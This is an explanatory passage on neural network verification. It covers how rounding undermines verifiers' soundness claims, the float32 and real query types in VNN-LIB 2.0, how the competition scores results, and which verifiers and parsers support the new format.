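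Trained networks rarely contain numbers this large, but even small errors matter where a requirement only just holds. Roy and colleagues cite a 2021 demonstration by Jia and Rinard, who found inputs to a trained network for which a complete verifier's claim of robustness was false in actual floating-point execution. Jia and Rinard also constructed networks that led an incomplete verifier to wrong results.

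A verifier has to account for rounding in both its own calculations and the network's. It should always round its lower limits down and its upper limits up, and those limits also have to include every result that rounding in the network could produce. The possible results depend on the order of operations. For example, adding 0.75 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting 16,777,216 from itself and then adding 0.75 gives 0.75. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so a proof has to fix the order or cover every possible order.

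Some verifiers account for rounding. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds remain sound for floating-point arithmetic. Another option is to prove a stricter requirement over the real numbers and show separately that rounding error can't exceed the added margin. In the example, a margin of 0.25 isn't enough, because rounding changes y by up to 1.

In version 2.0, the user chooses the number type of a query. A `float32` query is about the 32-bit floating-point numbers that the computer uses. A `real` query explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding, so the result may be wrong for the network as it runs. Roy and colleagues prefer this to excluding the many existing verifiers that assume real numbers, and they hope that developers will gradually move to full floating-point proofs.

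The competition doesn't quite follow this distinction. Its organisers check counterexamples by running the ONNX file in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. In the example above, a verifier that returns x = 0.75 would therefore earn 10 points. One that proves the requirement would lose 150, even if the query used the type `real` and the proof was correct.

### Which verifiers accept version 2.0

In 2026, every benchmark in the regular track had a version 2.0 file, and some in the extended track had only a 2.0 file. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of these files and used the 1.0 versions when a file contained features they did not recognize. α,β-CROWN entered all benchmarks, including those without a 1.0 version. Agate, a new, unfinished tool that came last, accepts 2.0 queries and combines the network and the query into a single model.

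Reading a file is much easier than solving every problem the language can express. *VNN-LIB Python*, one of the new parsers, can convert queries into the format of earlier competitions, so a developer can support the new syntax without changing the verification method. This works only for requirements that the older format can express. The standard therefore allows a verifier to support only part of the language. A common command, `supports`, reports which part, for example whether the tool accepts several networks or products of variables.

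The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports by installing each registered verifier, running the command and recording the result. Users can then search for a tool that handles, for example, polynomial conditions on a convolutional network. The reports come from the verifiers themselves and show which queries a tool accepts, but not how often it reaches an answer. The competition's organisers aim to move fully to version 2.0 in 2027.
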